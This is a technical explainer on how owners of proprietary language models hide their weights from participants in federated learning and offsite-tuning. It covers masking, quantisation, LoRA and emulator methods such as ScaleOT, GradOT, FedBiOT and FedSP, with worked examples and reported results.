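# Protecting Proprietary Model Weights in Distributed Training

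## What participants receive in distributed training and why owners want to hide it

In distributed training, several parties train one machine-learning model together, each supplying data, computers or both. In the best-known form, federated learning, a central server sends a model to the parties that hold the data, called clients, which train it on their own premises and return only the changes. *Enhancing Model Privacy in Federated Learning with Random Masking and Quantization* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case, in which an internet company wants to train a comprehensive medical model with the help of several hospitals. The hospitals want to keep their patients' records private. The company has spent heavily on a large language model and does not want the hospitals to end up owning a copy. Federated learning at least partly protects the records, because they never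 leave the hospitals, but it does not protect the company's model, because the server sends it to every hospital that takes part.

A model of this kind is, for practical purposes, a very long list of numbers called weights, plus a published or easily guessed recipe for combining them with an input. Anyone who has both can run the model, copy it and train it further. Model confidentiality (many papers call it "model privacy") means preventing participants from obtaining the owner's weights or any model that performs equally well.

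The obvious motive for hiding the weights is money. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) points out that the final training run is often the smaller part of the expense, since searching for a good design and good settings can cost more, and collecting the data adds to the total. The paper also gives a security motive. An attacker with a copy of the model can search at leisure for inputs that fool the original, or test whether a particular person's record was in the training data. In the medical case, that second risk falls on the patients, so the hospitals also have some interest in preventing a leak.

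### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, developed at Google for data on mobile phones. The server keeps the current global model, $w_t$. At the start of a round it picks some of the clients at random and sends each of them the whole of $w_t$. Client $k$ splits its own data into small batches and, for each batch $b$, adjusts the weights:

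$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is on that batch, and $\nabla \ell$ is its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The client steps the other way, by an amount that the learning rate $\eta$ controls. After one or more passes over its data it returns its own version of the model, $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then averages the versions, giving more weight to clients with more data:

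$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

where $n_k$ is the number of records that client $k$ holds and $n$ is the total. Suppose three hospitals hold 100, 300 and 600 records, and one particular weight starts the round at 0.50. The hospitals send back 0.40, 0.60 and 0.55. The new value is 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.55, and the server does the same for every other weight.

At this point each hospital has the complete model $w_t$ on its disk, with every weight at full precision, along with the version it has just retrained. If the server picks a hospital again, that hospital receives $w_{t+1}$, which also reflects training on the other hospitals' records. A client that takes part in the last round therefore lacks only the final averaging step. *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2023) notes that a free-rider can join, download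 the latest model and leave without contributing.

McMahan and colleagues gave participants the model deliberately. They wanted phone users to share the benefits of a common model, and a model that predicts the next word on a keyboard has to run on the phone anyway. Exposing the weights became a problem when owners wanted to use other people's data to train a model they meant to sell.

Most privacy tools for federated learning protect the clients' data from the server, rather than the model from the clients. One of them, secure aggregation, lets the server learn the sum of the clients' updates without seeing any single update. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) starts from its simplest form, in which pairs of clients agree on secret random numbers that cancel in the total. If two hospitals have updates of 3 and 5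 and agree on the number 40, one sends 43 and the other sends −35, and the server adds them to get 8. Secure aggregation doesn't hide the model from the clients, because it disguises only what they send to the server, and the server still sends them the model in a form they can read.

Strictly hiding the model means encrypting it or running the training inside sealed hardware on the client's machine. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a broad survey of the field, outlines both methods and describes them as resource-intensive. A less demanding approach is to send clients a proxy model, an altered or reduced version of the global model, and apply the updates they return to the global model itself.

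### Masking, quantisation and LoRA

Masking sets some weights to zero before the model leaves the server, so that clients never see their values. Xu and colleagues mask whole columns of a weight matrix. Each column disappears with probability $p$, and the server multiplies the surviving columns by $1/(1-p)$. Take $p = 0.5$ and this small matrix:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & -0.5 \\ 0.4 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

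If chance removes the second column, the client receives

$$\widetilde{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The doubling is meant to help training. Over many draws, each weight is zero half the time and twice its true value the other half, so its average is right and the layer's outputs keep roughly their usual size. The doubling doesn't hide the first column, since a client that knows $p$ can halve the numbers to recover it, but the client still lacks the second column.

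Quantisation rounds the weights to a small set of values. Engineers have long used it to save memory and bandwidth, and that is still its main use in federated learning, as Ikram, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization in Federated Learning*, make clear. For an owner with something to hide, the lost detail is the attraction. The usual method works block by block. The server cuts the matrix into blocks of consecutive weights, finds the largest absolute value in each block $X$, and computes

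$$\hat{X} = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{2^{\omega-1}-1}{\mathrm{absmax}(X)}\, X\right)$$

The bit width $\omega$ fixes how many values are available. With three bits the results are whole numbers from −3 to 3, and with two bits only −1, 0 and 1 remain. To use the weights, the client divides by the same scale factor. Here is a block of four:

| True weight | Sent at 3 bits | Client's value | Sent at 2 bits | Client's value |
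|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.133 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.40 | −3 | −0.400 | −1 | −0.400 |
| 0.31 | 2 | 0.267 | 1 | 0.400 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Quantization leaves the largest weight in each block unchanged, because that weight sets the scale, and rounds the smallest to zero. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) explains that engineers use blocks because, with a single scale for the whole matrix, one unusually large weight would stretch the range and force the others into a few values.

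LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. It is a way of fine-tuning a model without touching most of its weights. The original matrix $W_0$ stays fixed, and training changes only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is a small number. With $r = 1$:

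$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.3 \\ -0.2 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 \\ 0.2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

$B$ starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. There is no saving with a two-by-two matrix, but with a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix and a rank of 4, training updates 8,000 numbers instead of a million. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file that holds a fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

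LoRA also changes what the owner needs to hide. *Promoting Data and Model Privacy in Federated Learning through Quantized LoRA* (Zhu, Lv and colleagues, 2024) assumes that $W_0$ is a public base model and that the owner's only secret is $B$ and $A$, which are much smaller than $W_0$. Hiding only $B$ and $A$ doesn't help a company whose $W_0$ is itself proprietary, because the clients need $W_0$ to train.

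### What counts as stealing a model

Jagielski and colleagues classify model thefts by what the thief obtains. The most complete theft obtains the exact weights. A thief who can only query a model cannot recover these with certainty, because different weights can produce identical behavior. In many common networks, for example, doubling the weights leading into a unit and halving those leading out leaves every answer unchanged. This limit is reassuring for a company that sells access to its model over the internet, but it does not apply to FedAvg, where the server sends participants the weights themselves.

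A thief may only want a model that scores as well on the task as the original, whatever its weights. That is enough for a competitor who wants to sell a diagnostic service. Or the thief may want a model that makes the same decisions as the original, including its mistakes, which Jagielski and colleagues call fidelity. A copy can match the original's score but make different decisions. If the company's model reads 90 of 100 scans correctly, and a copy also reads 90 correctly but errs on ten different scans, the models disagree on 20 scans. This hardly matters for sales, but it makes the copy less useful for preparing attacks on the original, which depends on the two models sharing errors.

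Researchers have mostly evaluated proxy models by their scores. Zhu and colleagues define the owner's goal as preventing clients from obtaining a model that performs comparably to the final global one. They measure success by the performance gap, which is the global model's score minus the proxy's on the same test. Xu and colleagues use the same measure, comparing the best global model with the best proxy from any round, which is sensible because both sides will keep their best model. A wide gap is good evidence of protection against a client that simply runs the proxy, but weaker evidence of protection against one that tries to repair it. The gap also does not show how many individual weights have leaked.

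Repair takes computing power, which suggests another measure. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) divide the computing power a thief needs to produce an equally good model, including what the thief used to take part, by the computing power used to train the original. A ratio of 0.01 means the thief needs only a hundredth of the original computing power, while a ratio near 1 leaves little reason to steal the model.

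### Who might take it

The mildest threat is a single curious client that follows the training protocol but examines whatever the server sends in the rounds it joins. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* distinguishes this "honest-but-curious" client from a malicious one, which sees the same messages but may also tamper with the training.

A client that saves and compares the models from every round is harder to defend against than one that examines a single round. If the server draws a new random mask each round, a column missing from one model will probably appear in another. The column's values may be slightly out of date because training has continued, but weights tend to change little late in training.

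Colluding clients can pool the columns they receive and obtain at once what a single client would collect over weeks. If the server independently withholds a random tenth of the columns from each of two hospitals, only about one column in a hundred is missing from both. Xu and colleagues therefore add a mask that withholds the same columns from every client, so that no coalition can recover those columns by pooling.

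According to *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, an outsider who takes no part in training can eavesdrop on a badly secured connection with little more than ordinary packet-capture software, but standard transport encryption defeats passive listening. In *On Model Protection in Federated Learning against Eavesdropping Attacks*, Maity and Chakrabarti (2025) measured how much protection remains if the eavesdropper does get through, using the expected squared distance between a client's model and the eavesdropper's estimate of it. When clients send back whole models, as in FedAvg, the protection is zero. When they send only the difference between the model they received and the model they trained, some protection remains even if the eavesdropper intercepts every upload, because the differences alone do not determine the starting model.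 The analysis covers only uploads. In both versions the server broadcasts the full model at the start of the round, so an eavesdropper on that link would not need to estimate it.

The last suspect matters most when strangers pool their computers. Long and colleagues consider volunteer networks that split a model into consecutive groups of layers and give each participant one group, so that no participant is given the full model. An attacker can leave, rejoin under a new name, receive a different group, and repeat this until they have every group. Long and colleagues call this a piecewise Sybil attack, where "Sybil" is the security term for one party posing as many. Anonymous volunteers can do this far more easily than hospitals under contract, and a training run that lasts for months gives them time.

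### Why a proxy cannot simply be bad

The server needs gradients from the clients, so it can't just send them worthless random numbers. Instead, the clients compute a correction using altered weights, and the server applies it to the true weights. This works only if both sets of weights need similar corrections.

The weight with true value 0.31 in the block of four above shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the best value on a hospital's data is 0.35, with a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(w - 0.35)^2$. The gradient is then $w - 0.35$. At the true weight it is −0.04, so the weight should rise a little. The three-bit proxy uses 0.267 instead, which gives a gradient of −0.083, so the step is in the right direction but about twice as long. The two-bit proxy uses 0.400, which gives +0.05, so the server would lower the true weight when it should raise it.

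Zhu and colleagues argue that a proxy's gradients remain a good estimate because rounding to a list that includes zero never turns a positive weight negative or the reverse. This does not prove the point, because two weights with the same sign can have gradients that point in opposite directions, as 0.31 and 0.400 do in the example. Whether such errors average out over millions of weights and many batches has to be tested experimentally. Xu and colleagues, who ran such experiments, report that fewer bits make the proxy differ more from the global model but also bias the gradients more, which makes the global model worse. They found that three or four bits gave the best compromise.

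The client's job is to train the proxy, and training can repair the damage done by rounding. Dettmers and colleagues rounded language models to four bits, fine-tuned small LoRA adapters on top of the frozen, rounded weights, and matched the results of ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning. Their rounding was gentler than Xu and colleagues', with smaller blocks and a set of values fitted to the usual distribution of weights, so the result does not carry over directly. Still, a hospital with a four-bit copy of the company's model and plenty of its own records could try the same method, which might close a performance gap measured before fine-tuning.

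## Offsite-tuning: training against a compressed copy of the model

Offsite-tuning fine-tunes a proprietary model on another organisation's data without the owner sharing the full model or the other organisation sharing its data. Xiao, Lin and Han proposed it for large language models in *Offsite-Tuning* (2023). The owner sends the data holder a few of the model's layers to train and a compressed copy of the other layers to train them against. The data holder returns the trained layers, and the owner fits them into the full model. The original version has one data holder and a single exchange, but later schemes such as FedOT and FedBiOT extend it to many data holders.

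In this arrangement, a hospital receives a proxy model and fine-tunes it, so Xiao and colleagues measure the performance gap after fine-tuning. This partly addresses the worry that a client could use training to recover the performance lost to compression, but only for the kind of training the owner intends.

### Splitting and compressing the model

A language model of this kind is a stack of layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the layer below, alters it a little and passes it up. Xiao and colleagues divide the stack into the bottom two layers, $A_1$, the top two, $A_2$, and the layers in between, $E$. The four outer layers form the adapter, the only part that the data holder trains. They are ordinary layers of the original model at full precision, so they are much larger than a LoRA adapter. The adapter includes both ends of the stack because tuning both worked much better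 than tuning the same number of layers at the top or the bottom alone.

The owner then compresses $E$ into a smaller emulator, $E^*$. The basic method drops layers at regular intervals. If there are $m$ middle layers, numbered from 0, and the owner wants to keep $k$ of them, it keeps those numbered

$$i_j = \left\lfloor j\,\frac{m-1}{k-1} \right\rfloor, \qquad j = 0, 1, \ldots, k-1$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. OPT-1.3B, an openly released model with 1.3 billion weights, has 24 layers, of which 20 are in the middle. Keeping eight of them gives the numbers 0, 2, 5, 8, 10, 13, 16 and 19. Counting from the bottom of the whole model, the data holder receives layers 1 and 2, then 3, 5, 8, 11, 13, 16, 19 and 22, then 23 and 24.

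A model can still work to some extent with half its layers removed. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *CRaSh*, compared the outputs of successive layers in several models and found that they are very similar from about the fifth layer up. When one of these layers is removed, the next therefore receives an input close to its usual one.

An owner with computing power to spare can improve the emulator by distillation, which means training it to imitate the part it replaces:

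$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\| E^*(x_i) - E(x_i) \right\|^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the output of the bottom layers $A_1$ for the $i$-th piece of text. $E^*$ changes to match the output of $E$, which stays fixed. For their smaller models, Xiao and colleagues made one pass over a thirtieth of the Pile, a large public collection of text.

The hospital runs its records through $A_1$, $E^*$ and $A_2$ in turn, computes the loss and adjusts only $A_1$ and $A_2$. The corrections for $A_1$ pass back through the emulator, so a poor emulator gives poor corrections. The hospital returns the tuned layers, $A_1'$ and $A_2'$, and the owner assembles $A_1'$, $E$ and $A_2'$. With GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model with 1.6 billion weights, offsite-tuning with LoRA matrices inside the adapter layers ran 6.5 times as fast as ordinary fine-tuning and needed less than a fifth of the memory.

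### Four scores and three conditions

Xiao and colleagues judge the method by four scores on the data holder's task:

- The zero-shot score is that of the owner's full model before any tuning.
- The emulator score is that of $A_1'$, $E^*$ and $A_2'$ together, which is the model the data holder has at the end.
- The plug-in score is that of $A_1'$, $E$ and $A_2'$, which is the model the owner has at the end.
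- The full fine-tuning score is what the owner could reach if the model and the data were in one place.

For the exchange to suit both sides, three conditions must hold:

$$\text{zero-shot} < \text{plug-in}, \qquad \text{emulator} < \text{plug-in}, \qquad \text{plug-in} \approx \text{full fine-tuning}$$

If the first condition fails, the tuning was pointless. The second is the only one that concerns theft, because if it fails, the hospital can keep the emulator and has no reason to pay for the full model. The third limits what both sides lose by refusing to share.

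The table shows average percentage accuracy on eight question-answering tests, ranging from school science to reading comprehension. The models date from 2019 to 2022 and are tiny by current standards, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

| Model | Zero-shot | Tuned emulator | Plug-in | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, distilled emulator | 41.9 | 45.4 | 48.3 | 49.9 |
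| OPT-1.3B, distilled emulator | 42.5 | 46.6 | 49.0 | 49.9 |
| OPT-6.7B, layers dropped only | 48.4 | 35.6 | 53.0 | not run |
| BLOOM-7.1B, layers dropped only | 46.0 | 42.0 | 52.1 | not run |

On these averages, the two smaller models meet all three conditions, though they meet the second only narrowly. The tuned emulator also beats the owner's untuned model in both cases. A hospital that kept the tuned OPT-1.3B emulator would have about 63% of the improvement from offsite-tuning without using the full model again. On SciQ, a test of 1,000 science questions, the plugged-in model answered only seven more correctly than the emulator.

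The larger models show a far wider gap, of 17 points for OPT-6.7B and 10 for BLOOM-7.1B. Xiao and colleagues lacked the computing power to distil these emulators, and distillation narrows the gap, so these results don't show that bigger models are safer. They tested the effect of distillation on GPT2-XL using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Without distillation, the tuned emulator scored 30.48 and the plugged-in model 19.69. With it, they scored 17.64 and 14.94. Skipping distillation kept the hospital's copy weak, but tuning then barely improved the full model, which had scored 20.44 beforehand.

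The gap nearly vanished with image models. Xiao and colleagues tested two models with a billion weights each on six image datasets, and the emulator always came within one percentage point of the plugged-in model. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one pair scored 99.11% and 99.13%. They suggest that small and large models do about equally well on such tasks. If so, compression can't protect the owner there, because the data holder doesn't need the large model. Compressing the middle layers by pruning (deleting the smallest weights) or quantisation also left no significant gap on language tasks, so Xiao and colleagues settled on dropping layers.

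### ScaleOT: choosing layers by learned importance

Dropping every second or third layer ignores what each layer does. *ScaleOT* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2024) first estimates how much each layer matters. It also replaces each dropped layer with a "harmonizer", a small trainable network that roughly aligns the output of the layer below with the input the layer above normally receives.

Each layer $i$ has an importance score $s_i$. To build a trial network, ScaleOT draws a random number for each layer, uniformly between 0 and $\sigma(s_i)$, where $\sigma$ maps any score into the range 0 to 1. It divides the stack into four groups of neighbouring layers, keeps the half of each group with the highest draws, and replaces the other half with harmonizers. A higher score therefore makes a layer more likely to stay. Replacing a long run of layers at once can make training collapse, and the grouping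 prevents this.

Training alternates between the harmonizers and the scores. In one step ScaleOT builds a single trial network and trains its harmonizers on ordinary text. In the next it builds three trial networks, measures the loss $\mathcal{L}_j$ of each on held-out text, and gives each a reward:

$$r_j = e^{-\mathcal{L}_j} - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{t=1}^{3} e^{-\mathcal{L}_t}$$

Every layer that network $j$ kept then has its score changed:

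$$s_i \leftarrow s_i + r_j\,\sigma(s_i)\,(1-\sigma(s_i))$$

If the losses are 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4, the rewards are about 0.023, −0.001 and −0.022. If a layer has a score of 0 and survived only in the first network, its score would rise by 0.023 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.006. After many rounds, layers that repeatedly appear in low-loss networks have high scores.

The highest-scoring layer in each group joins the adapter, so the four trained layers need not be at the ends of the stack. By default, harmonizers replace a quarter of the model's layers. The owner then compresses the remaining middle layers by reducing the rank of some of their weight matrices. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into a sum of simple, rank-one matrices sorted by size. Keeping only the largest gives a low-rank approximation of the original. Yao and colleagues do this to the attention weights, which combine information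 from different words, but not to the feed-forward weights, which process each word separately. Compressing the feed-forward weights hurt both the plugged-in model and the emulator, while compressing the attention weights hurt mainly the emulator.

Most of ScaleOT's protection comes from the last step, rank compression. Without it, the tuned emulator for GPT2-XL averaged 48.5% and the plugged-in model 50.1%, a gap of 1.6 points, compared with 2.9 for the original method. Rank compression widened the gap to 4.3 points, with scores of 45.0% and 49.3%. Protection is weaker on some tasks than these averages suggest. On OpenBookQA, a set of 500 science questions, ScaleOT's tuned emulator scored 29.8%, one question short of the fully fine-tuned GPT2-XL, while the original method's emulator scored 24.0%.

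### GradOT: compressing so as to preserve gradients

ScaleOT searches by trial and error. Much the same group went on to ask which changes to the weights would do what an owner wants, and Yao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GradOT*, write the answer as a formula. They treat compression as adding an error $\delta$ to the weights $w$, so that the emulator has weights $\hat{w} = w + \delta$. The owner wants the emulator to have nearly the same gradients as the original, so that the adapter learns the right things, but a much higher loss, so that the emulator is of little use by itself. GradOT looks for the $\delta$ that minimises

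$$\left|\nabla \ell(\hat{w}) - \nabla \ell(w)\right| - \lambda\left(\ell(\hat{w}) - \ell(w)\right)$$

The second part is the privacy term. It has a minus sign, so a higher emulator loss improves the total, and $\lambda$ sets how much change in the gradients the owner will accept for it. Trying every possible compression would take forever, so Yao and colleagues use an approximation that they can compute for each weight matrix $w_i$ separately:

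$$\left\| \frac{\partial^2 \ell}{\partial w_i^2}\,\delta_i \right\|_1 - \lambda\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_i} \cdot \delta_i$$

The second derivative describes how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. Suppose two weights both equal 0.5, and set $\lambda = 1$. Deleting either means $\delta = -0.5$. The first has a second derivative of 0.2 and a gradient of −0.3, so deleting it shifts the gradient by 0.1 and raises the loss by 0.15, for a total of $0.1 - 0.15 = -0.05$. The second has a second derivative of 0.4 and a gradient of 0.1, so deleting it shifts the gradient by 0.2 and lowers the loss by 0.05, for a total of $0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25$. GradOT would delete the first weight because its total is lower.

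In practice, GradOT deletes larger pieces: rank-one components from attention matrices and whole internal channels from feed-forward blocks. In each case it chooses those with the best scores. Calculating exact second derivatives for billions of weights would take too much computation, so GradOT estimates them from gradients on 1,500 public questions. The emulators keep about 60% of the parameters in the small model and 70% in the 7-billion-parameter models.

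Here are the results for OPT-1.3B on the same eight tests, where full fine-tuning scores 49.9:

| Method | Emulator before tuning | Tuned emulator | Plug-in | Gap | Time to compress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, distilled | 39.2 | 46.6 | 49.0 | 2.4 | 60 hours |
| Original, layers dropped only | 28.2 | 43.2 | 46.5 | 3.3 | not given |
| ScaleOT | 32.6 | 46.2 | 49.9 | 3.7 | 5 hours |
| GradOT | 27.3 | 45.0 | 49.8 | 4.8 | 10 minutes |

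GradOT doubles the original distilled version's performance gap between the plugged-in model and the tuned emulator, and it takes minutes instead of days. On LLaMA-7B, a larger open model, the plugged-in models average 58.2% with both GradOT and ScaleOT, but ScaleOT leaves the data holder with a weaker emulator, which scores 49.8% after tuning compared with 52.1% for GradOT's. However, ScaleOT takes 57 hours, while GradOT takes less than two.

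Yao and colleagues also report that GradOT beats the original method by 4.1 points on LLaMA-7B. That lead may be overstated, because they give the original method a SciQ score of 83.5%, while Zhang and colleagues' earlier paper gives 93.5% and reports the same scores as Yao and colleagues on the other seven tasks. If 93.5% is correct, the lead is 2.9 points.

The privacy term helps less than one might hope. Yao and colleagues varied $\lambda$ for OPT-1.3B on OpenBookQA. For attention weights, changing $\lambda$ from zero to its default lowered the tuned emulator's score by 2.2 points and the plugged-in model's by only 0.8, a reasonable trade-off. For feed-forward weights, the same change lowered the emulator's score by 2.6 points and the plugged-in model's by 2.2, which widened the gap between them by 0.4 points, or two questions out of 500.

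One likely reason is that the formula measures the emulator's loss before the hospital tunes the adapter, and tuning then reduces that same loss. In the table, GradOT's emulator scores 12 points below the distilled original's before tuning, but after tuning the difference is 1.6 points.

Later work has also questioned whether plugging the adapter back in loses as little performance as these results suggest. In tests reported in *FedProxy* (2026), offsite-tuning methods consistently performed worse than fine-tuning with the data in one place. Kim, Kim and Bak (2023), in *PEMA*, object to the size of the emulator and the computation needed to distill it, and do without one. Instead, the owner runs the full model on the data holder's prompts and returns its internal representations, which the data holder uses to train a small adapter. A hospital using this method would have to send the owner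 text from its records, which offsite-tuning was designed to avoid.

### Rebuilding the model from the emulator

The argument that offsite-tuning protects the model relies on the tuned emulator scoring worse than the plugged-in model. But besides tuning the adapter, a thief could unfreeze the emulator, add new layers where some are missing, and train the whole model on public text as well as their own records.

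None of the papers on the original method, CRaSh, ScaleOT or GradOT tests this attack. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown the method to be free of leaks, and they leave rebuilding the full model to future research. No one appears to have published such an experiment since, so there is no figure for Long and colleagues' ratio of the thief's computing power to that used for the original.

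Such a thief would start at only a small disadvantage. When the owner drops layers without distilling, the remaining layers are exact copies. For OPT-6.7B, the data holder receives 22 of the 32 layers, and since it trained the final adapter itself, it lacks only the ten dropped layers of the finished model. ScaleOT exposes fewer exact weights, but its GPT2-XL emulator and adapter together still have 1.05 billion parameters, compared with 1.64 billion in the original model.

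There are also signs that the damage is easy to repair. Tuning four layers on the task's own training data raised the score of GradOT's OPT-1.3B emulator from 27.3% to 45.0%. Distillation on a small part of a public text collection repaired much of the damage to GPT2-XL. A client can't repeat this distillation exactly, because it requires the outputs of the original middle layers, but the client can train the emulator to predict the next word on the same text. It is unknown whether this would close most of the gap or only some of it, though experiments on other compressed models, covered in a later section, give some indication.

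Zhang and colleagues come closest to discussing the theft. Their method, CRaSh, groups similar neighbouring layers, keeps one from each group and runs it again in place of those it dropped. They regard this reuse as the most effective way to reconstruct the model, and a client could do it using only the layers it already has. On OPT-6.7B their tuned emulator averaged 48.2%, against 35.6% for the original method with the same number of layers. Reuse may not explain the whole gain, because CRaSh also keeps and trains different layers, and on OPT-1.3B reuse alone added less than half a point to the tuned emulator.

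"Offsite-Tuning: Transfer Learning without Full Model" offers the reassurance that the tuned emulator does not match even the untuned full model. The paper's results for the two larger models contradict this in six of 16 comparisons. On WebQuestions, which asks factual questions without offering answer choices, the LLaMA-7B emulator scored 25.7% after tuning, while the untuned original scored zero.

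An emulator that scores well on one task is not necessarily a good general-purpose model. Before tuning, GradOT's OPT-1.3B emulator scored 26.9% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. An owner who mostly cares about its model's general abilities has therefore lost less than one who planned to sell this hospital a diagnostic service. But retraining the emulator on public text would aim to restore those general abilities.

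The hospital can usually also send questions to the full model, because the exchange is meant to let it use the adapted model, and it can train its copy on the answers. Two studies of other systems suggest that this would work much better for someone who already has part of the weights. *Gecko* (2026) describes an experiment in which the owner hid some of the neurons in a model's first two layers and exposed the rest. The exposed part could not make accurate predictions alone, but with 5,000 queries, an attacker who had it built a copy 43 to 44 percentage points more accurate than one built with all the weights hidden.

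In *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, Huang, Li and colleagues studied language models with some layers locked inside secure hardware. They found that an attacker could reproduce a hidden top layer from the model's answers, and that hiding the same number of layers near the bottom gave better protection. The original version of offsite-tuning hides the middle layers and shares the bottom two. Neither experiment used an emulator, so the size of the effect could be quite different with offsite-tuning.

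A recent proposal tries to degrade the emulator without making it less useful for training the adapter. Zhong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LLEOT*, argue that existing emulators often keep substantial abilities, and raise the emulator's loss above the original model's by a fixed margin. Because perplexity is the exponential of the loss, a margin of 1 would multiply it by about 2.7. If the two losses differed by the same constant whatever the adapter's weights, their gradients with respect to the adapter would be identical, so the adapter would learn just as well. A client that trains only the adapter could not remove the margin, but one that also trains the layers it was supposed to leave frozen might be able to.

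The owner can also send fewer layers. Zhang and colleagues found that an emulator with six layers, four of them trainable, still improved a 32-layer model once the owner put the trained layers back into it. The improvement was smaller than with a larger emulator, and matching full fine-tuning required 50 to 60% of the model's layers.

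## FedSP and FedProxy: smaller stand-in models for federated clients

When several hospitals take part in offsite-tuning, the server has to combine their adapters, usually over many rounds. In *FederatedScope-LLM*, Kuang, Qian and colleagues (2023) added this multi-client version, which later papers call FedOT, to Alibaba's open-source package for federated fine-tuning. Each client trains a copy of the same adapter against the same frozen emulator. The server averages the adapters and sends the average back for another round.

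Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FedBiOT*, made two changes. The adapter consists of only the last two or four layers, so clients don't have to pass corrections back through the emulator, which roughly halves their computation. The server also distils the emulator again after every round, because the adapter has changed in the meantime. To the original method's distillation loss it adds

$$\lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\text{full model} \,\|\, \text{emulator and adapter}\right)$$

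Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' final predictions on public text differ when both use the latest adapter, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that difference.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open model with 32 layers, for three clients and tested it on 1,319 school mathematics problems. The owner's model solved 177 problems before any tuning. With a fifth of the emulator's layers dropped, FedBiOT's plugged-in model solved 200, while FedOT's solved 134, fewer than the untuned model. The clients' own copies solved far fewer, 49 with FedBiOT and 32 with FedOT.

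Wu and colleagues also say that FedBiOT reveals fewer original weights than FedOT because distillation alters the emulator, but this depends on how the owner does the distillation. In their pseudocode, the server copies the emulator's layers from the full model and puts all later changes in separate LoRA matrices, which it sends to the clients. A client that ignored those matrices would have 26 of the 32 original layers. Elsewhere they describe distilling the layers themselves before training starts, which would prevent this.

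### FedSP: a one-layer model and soft prompts

FedSP, which Dong, Xie and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Tunable Soft Prompts are Messengers in Federated Learning*, exposes much less. Each client receives an auxiliary model with a single transformer layer, and after that the clients and the server exchange only soft prompts.

A language model converts a text prompt into lists of numbers before processing it. A soft prompt is a set of similar lists whose numbers are adjusted directly in training and need not correspond to any words. FedSP adds soft prompts 40 positions long at every layer and trains them while keeping the model's own weights fixed. With GPT2-XL, the client and server exchange about 7 million numbers per round, compared with the model's 1.6 billion weights.

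GPT2-XL has 48 layers and needs a set of prompts for each, but the client has only one layer. The client runs that layer 48 times in a row, with a different set of prompts each time. Before this, the server distils the auxiliary model for 5,000 steps so that its final output resembles the full model's. Initializing the auxiliary model from the bottom layer worked better on most tests than initializing it from a middle or top layer.

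A round then goes as follows:

1. The server sends the current soft prompts to the clients.
2. Each client freezes the prompts and trains its auxiliary model on its own records. The server has already tuned these prompts on the full model, so this step should bring the auxiliary model closer to the full one.
3. The client freezes the auxiliary model and trains the prompts on the same records.
4. The server averages the returned prompts, attaches them to the full model and trains them further.

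Dong and colleagues tested FedSP with ten clients on seven question-answering datasets. The table gives average percentage accuracy.

| Method | GPT2-XL | OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 47.6 | 47.9 |
| FedSP | 50.3 | 50.2 |
| FedSP without distillation | 42.2 | 45.0 |
| FedSP without repeating the layer | 44.2 | 45.5 |
| FedSP without alternating training | 45.4 | 47.6 |
| Clients train prompts on the full model | 51.0 | 50.7 |
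| Full fine-tuning with all data in one place | 53.2 | 52.5 |

FedSP scores within a point of the version in which every client has the full model. Its client model has 7% of the weights, so this result would be remarkable if the improvement came from the clients.

### Where FedSP's improvement came from

The last step of the round is questionable because the server needs data to train the prompts further. Zhu and colleagues, who developed a competing quantisation-based method, point out that this data must be labelled and resemble the clients' own. They ran FedSP with and without the server's training, and with and without the clients', on four text-generation datasets, including restaurant descriptions and dialogue summaries. BLEU measures how many short word sequences the output shares with a reference text, on a scale from 0 to 100.

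| Version | Mean BLEU |
|---|---|
| FedSP | 26.42 |
| Without the server's labelled training | 0.14 |
| Without any client training | 29.64 |
| FedAvg with LoRA, no protection for the model | 36.04 |

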